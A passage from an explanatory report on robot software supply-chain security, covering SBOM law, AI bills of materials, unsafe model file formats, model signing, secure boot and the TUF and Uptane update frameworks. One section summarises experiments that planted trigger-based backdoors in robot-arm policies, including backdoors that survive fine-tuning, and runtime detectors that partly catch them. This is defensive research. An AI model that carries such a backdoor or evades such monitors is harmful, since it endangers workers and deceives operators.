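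The sample was only sixteen projects, and none was a robot. But the cause of the false alarms applies to other software too, because scanners of this kind match version numbers and do not examine how a program uses a package. Zhou and colleagues report that checking which functions a program calls removed 61.9% of the false alarms. Wider use of this check depends on vulnerability databases including the name of the faulty function, which they often omit.

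### ROS 2 packages, vendor binaries and containers

We can learn little about robots from the experiments with lock files, because robot programs are mostly in C++ and Python, and C++ has no single package manager that writes a lock file. A ROS 2 package lists its dependencies in package.xml, usually without exact versions. A separate tool translates the dependency names into the ones that Ubuntu or Python installers use.

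If the maker installs a ready-built version of the package through Ubuntu's package manager, a container scan will find the entry in the package database. If the maker compiles the package from source, as developers do when they have modified it, the database has no entry and the scanner may find only files it cannot identify. The maker most needs a record of modified packages, since an official fix may not work with them.

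A clean scan of ROS 2 software is hard to interpret. Haque, Erfan and colleagues (2025), in *Security Vulnerabilities in Software Supply Chain for Autonomous Vehicles*, scanned the dependencies of three open-source driving systems. They found no issues in Autoware Core, which runs on ROS 2, one in openpilot, and 91 in Apollo, which uses more than 1,500 libraries. They suggest that Autoware Core may be smaller or more self-contained. The scanner may also have failed to recognise some of its dependencies.

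Vendor binaries pose the same problem as the label reader, on a larger scale. The maker receives the motor-controller firmware, some camera drivers and the chip manufacturer's libraries as compiled files. It can scan them, although scanning has the weaknesses described above, or make an SBOM a condition of purchase. A small robot company buying a few hundred motor drives has little power to insist on an SBOM.

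Containers add software that the maker did not choose, because the maker usually starts from a base image, a ready-made container that someone else has filled with an operating system and common tools. *Software Dark Matter* cites an analysis of more than 3,500 images from Docker Hub, a public library of containers. In 51% of them, someone had installed at least one package by hand instead of through a package manager. Prominent SBOM tools missed 30% to 70% of these installations. They also failed to identify 22.7% of the packages that ran, some of which had known CVEs.

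Shen, Geng and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing is Not Believing*, collected usage figures for 4,429 ROS-related Docker images and 5,322 GitHub repositories. A few dozen images from verified publishers, such as the ROS project itself, accounted for 89.8% of 74.7 million downloads. The other 4,400 or so images shared 7.6 million downloads, an average of about 1,700 each. Only 76 of the GitHub repositories were official, and the full set had 3,636 owners. More than 2,000 of the repositories had fewer than five stars, the site's rough measure of popularity.

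Shen and colleagues stress that being unofficial does not make software malicious. Download counts also do not show how many robots use the software, since a company's build system may fetch the same image every night. The figures matter for SBOMs because a vulnerability search works only if someone has studied the component and reported its flaws. Probably nobody has done so for a package with one author and three stars. Even if the SBOM names such a package correctly and the search finds no vulnerabilities, the maker still knows almost nothing about the package's safety.

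The robot's cloud service changes too often for a component list written once per release to stay accurate. CISA warns that delivering a new SBOM for every change could overwhelm both the supplier and the customer. Model weights raise other problems, and CISA defers to separate G7 guidance on the extra SBOM fields for AI systems.

### What the law requires

From December 2027, the EU's CRA will require makers to draw up an SBOM in a common machine-readable format. The clause, as reproduced on cyberresilienceact.eu, requires the SBOM to cover "at the very least the top-level dependencies of the products". For the warehouse robot, a list that stopped at viewpipe could arguably meet this minimum, and a search of it for libframe would find nothing. But the same clause also requires makers to identify and document the vulnerabilities and components in their products, which is a broader duty, so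 a maker that stopped at viewpipe would still need some other way to learn about libframe.

A robot's owner has no right to see its SBOM. The glossary entry *Software bill of materials (SBOM)* explains that the maker need not publish the list but must give it to market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that enforce product rules, if they make a reasoned request. If the maker chooses to share the list with users, it must state in the product's instructions where to find it, according to the text of the law in Springlex (2024). Under the preamble on EUR-Lex, makers may assess their own compliance for products that the law does not class as important or critical. For a robot in that group, nobody outside the company might read the SBOM unless an authority asks for it.

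The 2021 US elements called for only top-level dependencies, which is also the CRA's minimum. CISA's 2026 revision calls for all components, including transitive ones, because CISA says tools can now find them. The revision is guidance, and CISA states that it creates no new requirements. The European Commission's digital department contributed to the text, but the text does not interpret or change EU law.

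The United States, by contrast, has loosened its rules on what federal agencies must demand from software suppliers. In January 2026 the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) withdrew two memoranda that had set uniform software security rules for suppliers. Their replacement, OMB's *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (2026), criticises the older policy as a whole for "unproven and burdensome software accounting processes". Agencies may still require suppliers by contract to provide a current SBOM on request and, for a cloud platform, one that covers the software actually running.

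Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) describes the result as a shift from uniform requirements to an agency-by-agency approach. A robot maker could therefore face detailed demands from one agency and none from another. For example, contractors for the Golden Dome missile-defence programme will need comprehensive bills of materials covering their whole supply chain, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Software Bill of Materials Guidance for Government Contractors* (2025). OMB's memorandum does not cover sales to private companies, so a private warehouse operator that wants a bill of materials has to negotiate for it.

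Medical devices are the main exception. Since 2023, section 524B of the US Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act has required an SBOM for any new "cyber device", meaning a medical device that contains software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to attack. A surgical robot with a network connection fits this description, so its manufacturer must give the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) a list of commercial, open-source and off-the-shelf components when applying for permission to sell it. *CISA Releases 2026 Minimum SBOM Elements*, by the software company FOSSA, notes that the 2021 elements became the reference point for the FDA's device guidance.

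The FDA receives a surgical robot's component list before the robot reaches a hospital. Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA), authorities will usually have to request the list after a product is on sale. The CRA excludes medical devices, so it does not cover surgical robots. US law requires no component list for a delivery cart, even though a hospital could use one alongside a surgical robot whose list the FDA has on file.

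### Incomplete, dangerous or unread

Critics of SBOM mandates can argue from the tool studies that a law requiring an SBOM requires an inaccurate document. Prado and colleagues warn that a company could unknowingly breach such a law through its choice of tool alone. The 2021 minimum elements included a request that recipients tolerate mistakes. The 2026 revision omits it because CISA believes recipients can now expect accurate data. That seems premature, since three leading tools never fill in the supplier.

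An incomplete list is still useful if its user treats it as incomplete. When a new CVE appears, a maker with a partial list can find some affected robots within minutes and then search by hand only for copies of the vulnerable component that the list misses, rather than searching by hand for everything. But a user may mistake a missing entry for proof of safety, and a minimum requirement that covers only top-level dependencies makes that mistake more likely.

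Another worry is that attackers could use an SBOM to see which known flaws to try. This has some basis when the list is public and the robot contains old components that its maker is slow to patch. But attackers can buy the robot and scan its files themselves, much as Laflamme and other researchers did with Unitree's machines. Keeping the SBOM secret also withholds it from the owner, who might otherwise disconnect a vulnerable robot.

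Neither the CRA nor CISA requires SBOMs to be published. CISA accepts access controls as long as authorised users and their security tools can still get the list. If the author withholds essential data, CISA lets customers treat the SBOM as incomplete. The list also needs protection from tampering, because someone could hide a vulnerable component by deleting its entry, a change that the author's signature would expose. In October 2026 ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published advice for smaller companies that includes a threat model for SBOMs.

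The best-supported complaint about SBOMs is that nobody reads them. *Software Bill of Materials in Software Supply Chain Security* (O'Donoghue, Hastings and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 40 studies. In one survey, only 31 of 138 practitioners used SBOMs received from others, and 20 of those did so weekly. The review also cites a Linux Foundation survey of 412 organisations, in which 18% had SBOM practices across the enterprise. These figures are old, since the search for studies ended in September 2024, and the CRA may change them.

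Programs should read SBOMs, as is usually argued, but a person still has to deal with what the programs find. When only 9 of 113 alarms are real problems, many people will stop checking them. The warehouse can do little about an alarm anyway, since it depends on the maker for repairs.

The list is therefore most useful to the maker, which can find an affected component and ship a repair to every robot that contains it. On this view, the CRA is roughly right to require makers to keep a list even if no customer sees it. The legal minimum is still too shallow, because it can omit a component such as libframe, and the maker can't search the list for a component that isn't on it.

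## Model files: listing, signing and hidden behaviour

A component list designed for code can record that a robot contains a model, but it reveals almost nothing about what the model does. It can give the name, version and hash of a file of model weights, and name PyTorch, the open-source library that runs the model. But two weight files can share a format, structure and library, and one might steer an arm around a worker's hand while the other steers it into the hand, because their numbers differ. An engineer could read the faulty function in libframe and check whether the robot calls it, but nobody can read billions of numbers that way.

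This matters more as makers let models control more of the robot. So far the warehouse robot has used a neural network only to find people, pallets and racks, while ordinary code decides how to move. Suppose the maker now adds a small arm that picks fallen parcels off the floor. A vision-language-action (VLA) model controls the arm by turning camera images and a written instruction into movements. Roboticists call any program that turns observations into actions a policy, and a VLA model is a learned policy because its behaviour comes from training data.

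The maker would probably build such a model by downloading a published base model and fine-tuning it, which means training it further on demonstrations of the maker's own task. Hugging Face's *LeRobot v0.6.0* (2026), the announcement of a new version of an open-source robot-learning framework, describes several candidates. One is NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7, which contains another NVIDIA model, Cosmos-Reason2-2B. That model builds on Qwen3-VL from the Chinese company Alibaba. If the maker chose GR00T N1.7, the parcel-picking policy would inherit behaviour from NVIDIA's and Alibaba's training, on data the maker has never seen.

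### The G7's minimum elements

On 12 May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published minimum elements for an AI bill of materials, which it calls an "SBOM for AI". CISA and the cybersecurity agencies of the other six G7 countries issued the document with the European Commission. Its 50 elements, in seven groups, supplement the general SBOM elements, since an AI system is still software. The table fills in the AI elements for the parcel-picking arm. The entries are invented, except for the names of existing software and models.

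| Group and number of elements | What it records | Entry for the parcel-picking arm |
|---|---|---|
| Metadata (10) | The list itself: author, version, format, signature, tool, date and stage of production | Written by the maker after the build, on 2 November 2026, in CycloneDX; signed |
| System-level properties (9) | The whole AI system: components, data flows, use of data, field of application | Parcel policy and people detector; images go from two cameras to the on-board computer; pictures of failed grasps go to the maker's cloud for retraining |
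| Models (13) | Each model's identity, producer, hash, structure, training, licence, limitations and lineage | parcel-policy 1.0, fine-tuned from GR00T N1.7; SHA-256 hash of the weights; often drops shrink-wrapped parcels |
| Dataset properties (10) | Each dataset's content, origin, hash, statistics, sensitivity and licence | 4,000 demonstrations recorded by staff in two warehouses, with workers' faces visible; for the base models, whatever their publishers disclose |
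| Infrastructure (2) | Software needed to run the system, and a link to a hardware list if there is one | Linux, graphics drivers, PyTorch, LeRobot; no hardware list |
| Security properties (4) | Protective measures, certifications, security contact, link to known vulnerabilities | Signature check before loading; no certification; links to the maker's security pages |
| Key performance indicators (2) | Security test results and operating figures | Success rate with unfamiliar objects in view; 90 milliseconds per decision |

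If researchers discover that someone has tampered with a published base model, they can publish the hash of the bad file so that anyone who runs that exact file can find it. But fine-tuning changes the weights, so the parcel policy has a different hash from its base model. The maker would need the lineage entry to know that its own policy may be affected. Lineage may also matter for access to the US market, because the US definition of restricted robots refers to model weights.

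Other entries are less useful to a scanner. The working group accepts a link to a web page as documentation of a model's training and of the use of data, and a scanner can't do much with that. The vulnerability element can also be a fixed link to the provider's own repository. The working group acknowledges that the list has to be connected to scanning tools and security advisories to be sufficient, but there is no public database of bad behaviour in learned policies for those tools to search.

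For robots, the most striking omission is autonomy. The working group considered an element for how far a system makes its own decisions, which would help assess the damage from a compromise. It left this out partly because jurisdictions may deal with autonomy elsewhere, for example in safety rules. A policy that only suggests a grasp to a human operator could therefore have nearly the same list as one that moves the arm unsupervised.

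None of the 50 elements is compulsory. Morgan Lewis' *US CISA, G7 Partners in Europe and Asia Release Minimum Elements* (2026), a client note from a law firm, compares them with binding rules. The EU's AI Act will require technical documentation for "high-risk" AI systems that overlaps with the G7 elements, so the maker of a high-risk robot could use one set of records for both. In the US, makers of networked medical devices must supply an SBOM, and the FDA may refuse to accept an application with a deficient one. For the US rule on Chinese and Russian technology in connected vehicles, the Commerce Department first proposed that companies file a bill of materials every year. After objections about sensitive information, it asked them only to certify their due diligence and keep supporting documents.

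The CRA's SBOM duty will cover the warehouse robot, but it is unclear whether the duty extends to the model's weights. The law defines software as the part of an information system that consists of computer code, and a maker could argue that a file of learned numbers is not code. The warehouse therefore has the best chance of getting an AI bill of materials if it asks for one in the purchase contract. Morgan Lewis expects such requests to become more common.

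### Model files that run code when opened

A model file can also contain malicious code, regardless of what the model has learned. Many developers save models with pickle, Python's built-in method for storing objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the stored objects, and those instructions can call functions. Anyone who writes such a file can therefore make it run commands on the computer that opens it, before the model itself runs.

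Zero Day Initiative's *Hugging Face PyTorch Image Models checkpoint Deserialization of Untrusted Data* (2026) describes a July 2026 vulnerability in a widely used library of image-recognition networks. An attacker who persuaded someone to open a malicious checkpoint (a saved copy of a model) could run code with the same rights as the program that opened it. Version 1.0.26 of the library fixes the flaw. At a robot maker, the person at risk is probably an engineer trying out downloaded models on a machine that can also reach the company's source code.

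Hugging Face, which hosts models for download, created a safer format called Safetensors. A Safetensors file has a header that gives the name, shape and position of each block of numbers, followed by the numbers. It contains no instructions to run, so the loading program only copies the numbers into memory. LeRobot can save a model as a single Safetensors file even if the model was trained across several processors. PyTorch has also restricted what its own loader accepts from a pickle file by default. But a weights file does not contain the program that defines the model's structure, and some publishers supply that program as Python files in the same folder, which can run harmful code just as a pickle file can.

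LeRobot itself had a serious pickle flaw in its network code. The framework lets a robot send its observations to a separate computer, the policy server, which runs the model and returns actions. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-25874* (2026), versions up to 0.5.1 used pickle to decode these messages, over connections with no login or encryption. An attacker who could reach the server over the network could run commands on it, and the robot's client program had the same weakness. VulnCheck's *LeRobot Unsafe Deserialization Remote Code Execution via gRPC* (2026) rates the flaw 9.3 out of 10. Using Safetensors for the weights would not have prevented the attack, because the dangerous data arrived in the messages.

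Valentin Lobstein, who published the details, pointed out that the code contained comments that made a security checker ignore the risky lines. Another researcher had reported the same flaw in December 2025. In a reply quoted by The Hacker News (2026), Steven Palma, the project's technical lead, described LeRobot as "primarily a research and prototyping tool" and said its deployment security had not been a strong focus. That fairly describes how the project began, but makers build products from research tools, and such a product's component list would show LeRobot like any other component. The maintainers planned a fix for version 0.6.0, which Hugging Face released on 7 July 2026. The release announcement mentions hundreds of bug fixes but not this one, so a maker that uses the policy server should check whether the code includes it.

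### Signing a model, step by step

A safe format does not show who made a file. In April 2025 the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group within the Linux Foundation, released version 1.0 of a tool for signing models. It signs a whole folder because a model usually has several files. The parcel policy has three that matter: the weights, a description of the network's structure, and a short list of scaling factors that convert the network's output into real distances and angles. Someone who doubled those factors would double every movement of the arm without changing the weights.

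The maker can sign with its own secret key or through Sigstore, a free public signing service. With Sigstore, the process is as follows:

1. The maker's build server calculates a SHA-256 hash of every file in the folder and writes the file names and hashes into a list called a manifest.
2. The server creates a new key pair and logs in to Sigstore under the maker's identity, such as a company account or a named build job. Sigstore issues a certificate that links the public key to that identity for about ten minutes.
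3. The server signs the manifest and deletes the secret key. Sigstore records the signature and the time in a public log that anyone can search.
4. The server puts the manifest, signature, certificate and a receipt from the log into one small file, which travels to the robot with the model like any other part of an update.
5. The robot checks the signature on the manifest, then checks that the certificate comes from Sigstore and names the maker. It uses the log receipt to confirm that the signing took place while the certificate was valid.
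6. The robot hashes the files it received and compares them with the manifest. It refuses to load the model if a file is altered, missing or extra.

The robot has to check the name in the certificate as well as the signature. Anyone with a suitable account can get a genuine Sigstore signature, so a robot that accepted any valid signature would accept a model signed by an attacker. Hashing the model could also add many seconds to the robot's start-up, since a model with three billion weights of two bytes each fills 6 gigabytes.

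With Sigstore, the maker has no long-lived secret key that could be stolen, and it can search the public log for signatures that someone else made in its name. An attacker who takes over the maker's account or build server can still sign models, but the signatures will appear in the log. Signing with the maker's own key is simpler for a robot that rarely connects to the internet, because the robot needs only the matching public key, whereas Sigstore requires up-to-date copies of the service's keys. The maker's own key is probably the better choice for a fleet that accepts models from only one company, while Sigstore suits published base models that thousands of strangers download.

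Fine-tuning a model invalidates its signature. If NVIDIA signs a base model, the maker can check that signature after downloading the model, but has to sign the fine-tuned version itself. The robot can then verify that the parcel policy came from the maker, but cannot verify what was done to the model before that.

### Backdoors in robot policies

A policy that someone corrupted before the maker signed it would pass all of these checks: it would load safely from Safetensors, match its hash and carry a genuine signature. Such a policy contains a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model encounters a trigger, such as a particular object in the camera image. The attacker plants the behaviour during training, so the file contains no malicious code.

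Zhang, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoors in Learning-Based Industrial Robotic Arm Manipulation*, tested a backdoor on two commercial arms, a FANUC and an xArm, which sorted screws by colour and packed items into boxes. The team altered five of the training demonstrations, about a tenth of the total, so that the arm would drop an item when an ordinary workshop object lay in a certain part of the scene. The arms completed 37 of 40 runs without the object and dropped the item as intended in 36 of 40 runs with it. The team calls the study preliminary and reports no figures for an unaltered policy, so the claim that the backdoor did not reduce normal performance rests only on the high success rate. Even so, a warehouse that ran acceptance tests without the object would have had little reason to reject these arms.

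Ordinary safety limits do not catch such an attack, because dropping a screw breaks no limit on speed, force or joint position. Further training on clean data did not help much. In five sorting runs with the trigger present, the attack still succeeded three or four times, and the arm never completed its task. A filter that removed suspicious objects from the image if they were away from the work area did far better. The arm completed all five runs, although the team counted one successful attack. On a small computer of the kind robots carry, the filter reduced output from 32 to 29 task cycles in ten minutes. It would miss a trigger placed on the workpiece, or one hidden in a spoken or written instruction. *When Attention Betrays* (2026) proposes a similar defence, which masks suspicious parts of the image and reconstructs them without retraining the policy.

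A backdoor hidden in a downloaded model may survive the maker's own fine-tuning. In *Inject Once Survive Later*, Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in base models and then fine-tuned the models on clean data, as an unsuspecting user would. In simulated table-top tasks with the OpenVLA model, the attack still had an average success rate of 95.3% after fine-tuning, compared with 31.7% for an earlier method. Compressing the input images, adding noise to them or resetting up to a fifth of the model's modules still left the rate above 87%.

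The attack success rate on a real robot arm was 79.8%. Zhou, Wei and colleagues measure success by how much the robot's task performance falls when the trigger, a blue mug, is present. The arm completed only 28.3% of its tasks without the mug and about 5% with it. The experiment shows that a backdoor can disable a real robot after fine-tuning, but not that an attacker can make the robot carry out a chosen harmful action four times out of five.

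Another defence is to monitor the policy while it runs. *TMT* (2026) introduces a detector that learns the normal pattern of the network's internal signals and raises an alarm when they deviate from it. The paper compares it with ten other methods on three backdoors in simulation, using tasks the detectors had not seen. The table gives the share of triggered runs that each detector caught, with the false-alarm rate on normal runs in brackets.

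| Effect of the backdoor | *TMT* | Best detection rate among the ten others |
|---|---|---|
| The task fails | 100% (0.57%) | 100% (0.57%) |
| The robot pursues the attacker's goal | 83.43% (8.57%) | 42.86% (42.86%) |
| The gripper opens | 73.6% (0%) | 26% (0%) |

The middle row is the most worrying because a robot that smoothly carries the wrong object to the wrong place looks much like one doing its job, whereas fumbling is easy to notice. The best of the other methods in that row raised alarms equally often with and without the trigger, so its alarms were no use for detecting it. Even the new detector's false-alarm rate of 8.57% would mean about 43 needless stops for an arm that did 500 jobs a day.

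The detector must also first catch the backdoor on a familiar task, because it uses that incident to choose which part of the network to watch. With only the half that does not depend on an earlier incident, it caught 15.2% of the gripper attacks. On a real arm, *TMT* caught every attack on two unfamiliar tasks with no false alarms, but so did one of the older methods, which suggests this test was easier. Retraining the corrupted policies to ignore the trigger restored their success rates to between 92.2% and 95.5%. That repair required pairs of images that matched except for the trigger, so a maker could use it only after identifying the trigger.

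All these researchers planted the backdoors they studied. Their experiments show that the attack is feasible and that current defences are patchy, but not that anyone has distributed a corrupted robot policy.

### Combining provenance with testing

The best way to address the limits of signing is to combine provenance, the record of where a model and its data came from, with tests of how the model behaves. Each makes up for part of what the other lacks. Provenance narrows down who could have planted a backdoor. If the maker's own staff recorded all the demonstrations and the maker kept a hash of each recording, an outsider could not swap five of them undetected. Someone could also watch a few thousand recordings before training, though it would be tedious. Nobody can do the same for the data behind a large base model, so the maker depends on the publisher there. Zhou, Wei and colleagues call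 for audits before a base model is released, which makes economic sense because one audit could serve every company that builds on the model.

Testing has a different weakness because its results apply only to scenes like those tested. If the arm completes 300 varied test runs without dropping a parcel, the maker can be about 95% confident that the true drop rate in such scenes is below 1%, because a policy with a 1% rate would complete 300 runs without a drop only about 5% of the time. But if no test scene contained a blue mug, the runs provide no evidence about how the arm behaves when one is present. Testers should scatter everyday objects around the scene and vary the wording of instructions, but the number of possible triggers has no limit.

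A maker can also limit the damage from a backdoor that it fails to find. Feng and colleagues recommend software and hardware safeguards that block unsafe commands during operation. In the warehouse, a separate safety controller could cut power to the arm whenever the laser scanner detects a person within reach, whatever the policy commands. This would not prevent less serious harm, such as dropped parcels, as the experiments on the FANUC and xArm show.

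Signing keeps the test results useful after the robot leaves the factory. A test report applies only to the exact files tested, so it should contain their hashes. The robot's signature check can then confirm that the robot is running the same files. The old results no longer apply after any retraining, so a maker that retrains the parcel policy every month has to repeat the tests every month or send its customers an untested model with a valid signature.

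## How a signed update reaches a robot

A valid signature shows that the maker approved a file. Before installing the file, the robot must also check that it is the newest version, suits the robot's hardware and works with the other software on board. The robot must also be able to recover if the installation fails.

Version 7.3.1 of the warehouse robot's software, for example, replaces the label reader with its supplier's new build, which uses libframe 2.4.3, the first version without the picture-decoding flaw. It also contains new firmware for the two motor controllers.

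### From the build server to the restart

1. The maker's build server compiles the source code and packs the result into an image, a single file with the complete contents of a disk partition. A second server can repeat the build from the same source. If both produce the same hash, an attacker would have had to corrupt both servers in the same way.
2. The build server sends the image's hash to a signing device, which holds a secret key and never releases it. Staff approve the release, and the device returns a signature.
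3. The maker uploads the image to a repository, the server from which robots fetch updates. Signed metadata goes with it, in small files that give the image's name, size, hash and version.
4. The robot downloads the metadata first, then the image, while it goes on carrying racks. It stops reading at the stated size, so a hostile server cannot fill its disk with endless data.
5. The robot checks the signatures, the hash, the version number and the hardware model.
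6. The robot's disk has two system partitions, A and B. The robot is running from A, so it writes the new image to B. A power cut at this point does no harm, because A has not changed.
7. Once the robot has parked, it restarts from B under secure boot, a start-up process in which each stage checks the signature of the next before running it.
8. The new software tests itself. It confirms, for example, that the cameras deliver pictures and that both motor controllers answer. If the tests succeed, it marks B as good. If it crashes or hangs, the bootloader goes back to A after a few attempts.

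A small motor controller often has room for only one copy of its firmware. Uptane, an open standard for updating the many small computers in ground vehicles, recommends that such a unit back up its working firmware elsewhere before updating, for example on the main computer. The main computer can then restore the old firmware if the new version fails, as long as the controller's bootloader still runs.

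The robot must be able to return to 7.3.0 if the trial of 7.3.1 fails, but once 7.3.1 works, nobody should be able to put the flawed 7.3.0 back into use. The maker can keep a minimum version number in protected memory and raise it only after the new version passes its tests. The robot will then refuse to start the copy of 7.3.0 in partition A, so it should copy 7.3.1 there to have a usable spare.

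Secure boot is a series of checks that a device makes on its own software, starting from hardware or unchangeable code called the root of trust. At the factory, the maker burns the hash of its public key into fuses, tiny links in the chip that can change only once. When the device powers on, code in read-only memory loads the bootloader and the public key that comes with it. This code checks that the key's hash matches the one in the fuses, then uses the key to check the bootloader's signature. The bootloader then checks the core of the operating system in the same way.

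Many systems use a hash tree because hashing a partition of several gigabytes at every start would take too long. The build server hashes each small block of the partition, then hashes groups of those hashes, and continues until one value is left, which the maker signs. The running system can then check each block when a program reads it.

Secure boot checks software only as it loads. An attacker who breaks into the label reader with a malformed picture may control the robot until the next restart. The restart removes any altered program, but it may not remove a malicious entry in the settings, because the robot has to be able to change its own settings. The 2025 Bluetooth attack on Unitree's robots ran commands hidden in the Wi-Fi settings.

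The start-up code can also have flaws. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes one in EDK II, the open-source project behind most server firmware. An unreleased Anthropic model and a team at Google found it at about the same time. According to MadRobot's *An unreleased Anthropic AI found an 18-year-old hole in the firmware* (2026), the flaw is in the driver that lets a machine start over a network. An attacker who can send the machine a crafted error message during start-up can run code before secure boot can block it. The attack needs no password, and the project rates the flaw's severity 9.5 out of 10.

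A robot that starts from its own disk normally does not use that driver, but the maker's build servers may well use it, since data centres routinely install and recover servers over the network. An attacker on a build server can corrupt an image before anyone signs it. A fix exists, but Anthropic expects it could take months to reach machines in use, and The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026) reported in December that firmware updates were still rolling out.

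### Parking first, and updating a few robots at a time

A robot that restarts in a busy aisle with a rack on its back blocks the aisle, and its main computer does not control the wheels for a minute or more. Uptane advises installing an update only when certain preconditions hold, such as the vehicle being parked. Before installation, the warehouse robot should put down its rack, reach a charging bay and apply brakes that hold without software. The parcel-picking arm should release its parcel and fold itself away. The cloud service also has to stop assigning jobs to the robot until the update is over.

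Some machines cannot reach a safe state just by stopping. Sabouri (2026), in *Cybersecurity of Teleoperated Quadruped Robots*, compares a wheeled robot, which is stable at rest, with a four-legged one, which has to correct its balance 100 to 1,000 times a second. On stairs, a delay of 50 milliseconds can make the four-legged robot miss a step and fall. A drone that loses control in the air will probably crash. A four-legged robot should therefore lie down before it restarts, and a drone should land first. Four-legged robots certainly need constant balancing, but the exact delay that would make one fall is uncertain, because only 15 of the roughly 130 sources in Sabouri's survey tested their findings on such robots.

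The warehouse operator should have some control over when updates are installed. If the maker could restart a whole fleet at noon, it could stop the warehouse's work, and so could anyone who had broken into the maker's servers. A reasonable compromise is to let the operator postpone an update until the end of a shift, but not indefinitely.

Faulty updates are more common than malicious ones, and makers limit the damage by releasing updates in stages. Suppose the maker has sold 2,000 of these robots, and version 7.3.1 has a fault that stops one robot in 20. If every robot installs it on the same night, about 100 stop. If the maker starts with 20 robots, the chance that at least one stops is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If it starts with 100, the chance is above 99%, and about five robots stop.

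This calculation assumes that the fault occurs at random. If it affects only robots with a certain camera, and the first group has none of those, the trial will miss the fault however large the group is. The first group should therefore include every hardware version and several kinds of site. The cloud service also has to work with both software versions while the release is rolling out.

Staging carries a risk when the update repairs a security flaw. Uptane's threat model includes attackers who compare two versions of a firmware file to find out what the newer one fixes. Someone who obtains 7.3.1 from one of the first robots could locate the libframe flaw and use it against robots that don't have the update yet. A maker could sensibly take two weeks to roll out a new feature but only a day or two to roll out a fix for a flaw that attackers are already exploiting.

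### Old files with valid signatures

An attacker who controls the warehouse Wi-Fi without having a secret key cannot forge version 7.3.1, but can still choose which of the maker's genuine files the robot receives. The *Security* page of The Update Framework, an open-source project that designs protections for update systems, lists several ways to exploit this.

In a rollback attack, the attacker offers the robot an older version, such as 7.3.0, and exploits the flaw it brings back. In a freeze attack, the attacker answers every request with the same old files, so the robot cannot detect that 7.3.1 exists. In a mix-and-match attack, the attacker combines genuine files that the maker never released together.

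A mix-and-match attack can be worse on a robot than on a server. Suppose the old and new motor firmware both have valid signatures, but the old version reads speed commands in centimetres per second and the new one reads them in millimetres per second. The new navigation program sends the command 500 to both wheels, meaning half a metre per second. If only the left controller has the new firmware, the right wheel's target speed is ten times the left's, and the robot swings round instead of driving straight.

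The Update Framework (TUF) deals with these attacks by dividing signing authority among four roles. Each role has its own keys and signs its own metadata file.

| Role | What it signs | What it prevents |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The public keys of all four roles, and how many signatures each role needs | Use of keys that the maker never approved or has since revoked |
| Targets | The name, size and hashes of each image | Altered or oversized images |
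| Snapshot | The version number of every targets file in the current release | Mix-and-match attacks |
| Timestamp | The version number and hash of the newest snapshot file | Freeze attacks, because this file expires quickly |

All four files carry version numbers, which block rollback attacks. Suppose the robot last accepted timestamp 90, snapshot 61 and targets 40. For the new release, the maker publishes timestamp 91, which lists snapshot 62. Snapshot 62 lists targets 41, which gives the size and hash of the image.

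If the attacker sends timestamp 89, the robot rejects it because the number is too low. If they send the genuine targets 40 with snapshot 62, the robot rejects them because the numbers do not match. They can keep sending timestamp 90, but only until it expires. After that, the robot can report that it may be missing an update, but it cannot get the update while the attacker blocks the network.

How soon the timestamp should expire is a matter of judgement. If it is valid for a day, an attacker can hide an update for about a day at most, but a two-day failure of the maker's signing server leaves every robot unable to update. Sigstore's *Why does it need to be so TUF?* calls this part of the design "by far the most controversial", because it addresses a fairly narrow threat. It seems worthwhile for robots, because warehouse staff may not notice for months that updates have stopped. A robot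 whose timestamp has expired should refuse updates but keep operating.

If an attacker sets back a robot's clock, the robot will accept expired files. Uptane's *Best Practices* therefore calls for each unit to securely receive a fairly recent time as soon as it powers on.

The root role lets the maker recover from the theft of keys. A new root file needs enough signatures from the old root keys and enough from the new ones. A robot that has been in storage processes every root file it missed, in order. A new root file can also undo a fast-forward attack, in which a thief with the timestamp or snapshot key issues files with enormous version numbers so that every later genuine file looks old. When the root file replaces those keys, the robot deletes its stored timestamp and snapshot files and starts counting versions again.

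### Uptane's two repositories

A robot maker that releases updates in stages has to tell each robot what to install. The server that does this must sign instructions on demand, so its secret key has to be online, where an intruder could use it. The Linux Foundation's *Secure OTA Updates for Vehicles with Uptane* (2017) argues that earlier systems forced a choice between customising updates for each vehicle and staying secure after a break-in.

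Uptane avoids the choice by using two repositories, each with all four TUF roles. The Image repository holds every image the maker has released. People control it and rarely change it, and they can sign its metadata with offline keys. The automated Director repository looks up the robot in a private database of parts and installed versions, works out which images are compatible, and signs an instruction for that robot with an online key. The main computer installs an image only if both repositories give the same file name, length and hashes for it.

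| Keys the attacker has stolen | What the attacker can do to the main computer |
|---|---|
| Director only | Withhold updates, or order a bad combination of genuine images. They cannot add their own software. If the offline keys also sign release counters and hardware identifiers, the robot rejects older images and images for other hardware. |
| Image repository only | Sign a malicious image, but no robot receives an instruction to install it. |
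| Both | Install anything on any robot. |

Uptane's threat model assumes that an attacker does not control both repositories. It also leaves out physical tampering and a corrupted build server, so two repositories would not have stopped an intruder who altered version 7.3.1 before anyone signed it.

The motor controllers, which turn the robot's wheels, may be its least protected processors. A small processor that can check only one signature may do what Uptane calls partial verification, which relies on the Director's targets file alone. Someone who stole the key that signs that file and could send messages on the robot's internal bus could install their own motor firmware. According to Uptane's *Best Practices 2.0.0*, such a unit also has "no truly secure way to invalidate a signing key", because it does not process the root file. A motor drive that can do the full check is worth a higher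 price where the maker has a choice.

The Image repository can also delegate signing. The company that makes the motor drive could sign its firmware with a key that the robot accepts only for certain file names and hardware models, so a thief who stole the key could not use it to sign firmware for the cameras. The robot maker can also require two parties to sign the same image, such as the drive's manufacturer and the robot maker's safety testers.

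Each time a robot checks for updates, it sends the Director a list of what it has installed, with a signed report from each controller. The maker can use these reports to see which robots are still on 7.3.0 and whether an update has failed, though proving to an outsider what software a robot is running requires attestation. The chair of Uptane's standards committee wrote in a blog post that robotics companies have been using the standard for some years. The chair is paid to work on a commercial Uptane service and gives no figures for robots, so it is hard to judge how common Uptane is in robotics.

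### Two signatures out of three

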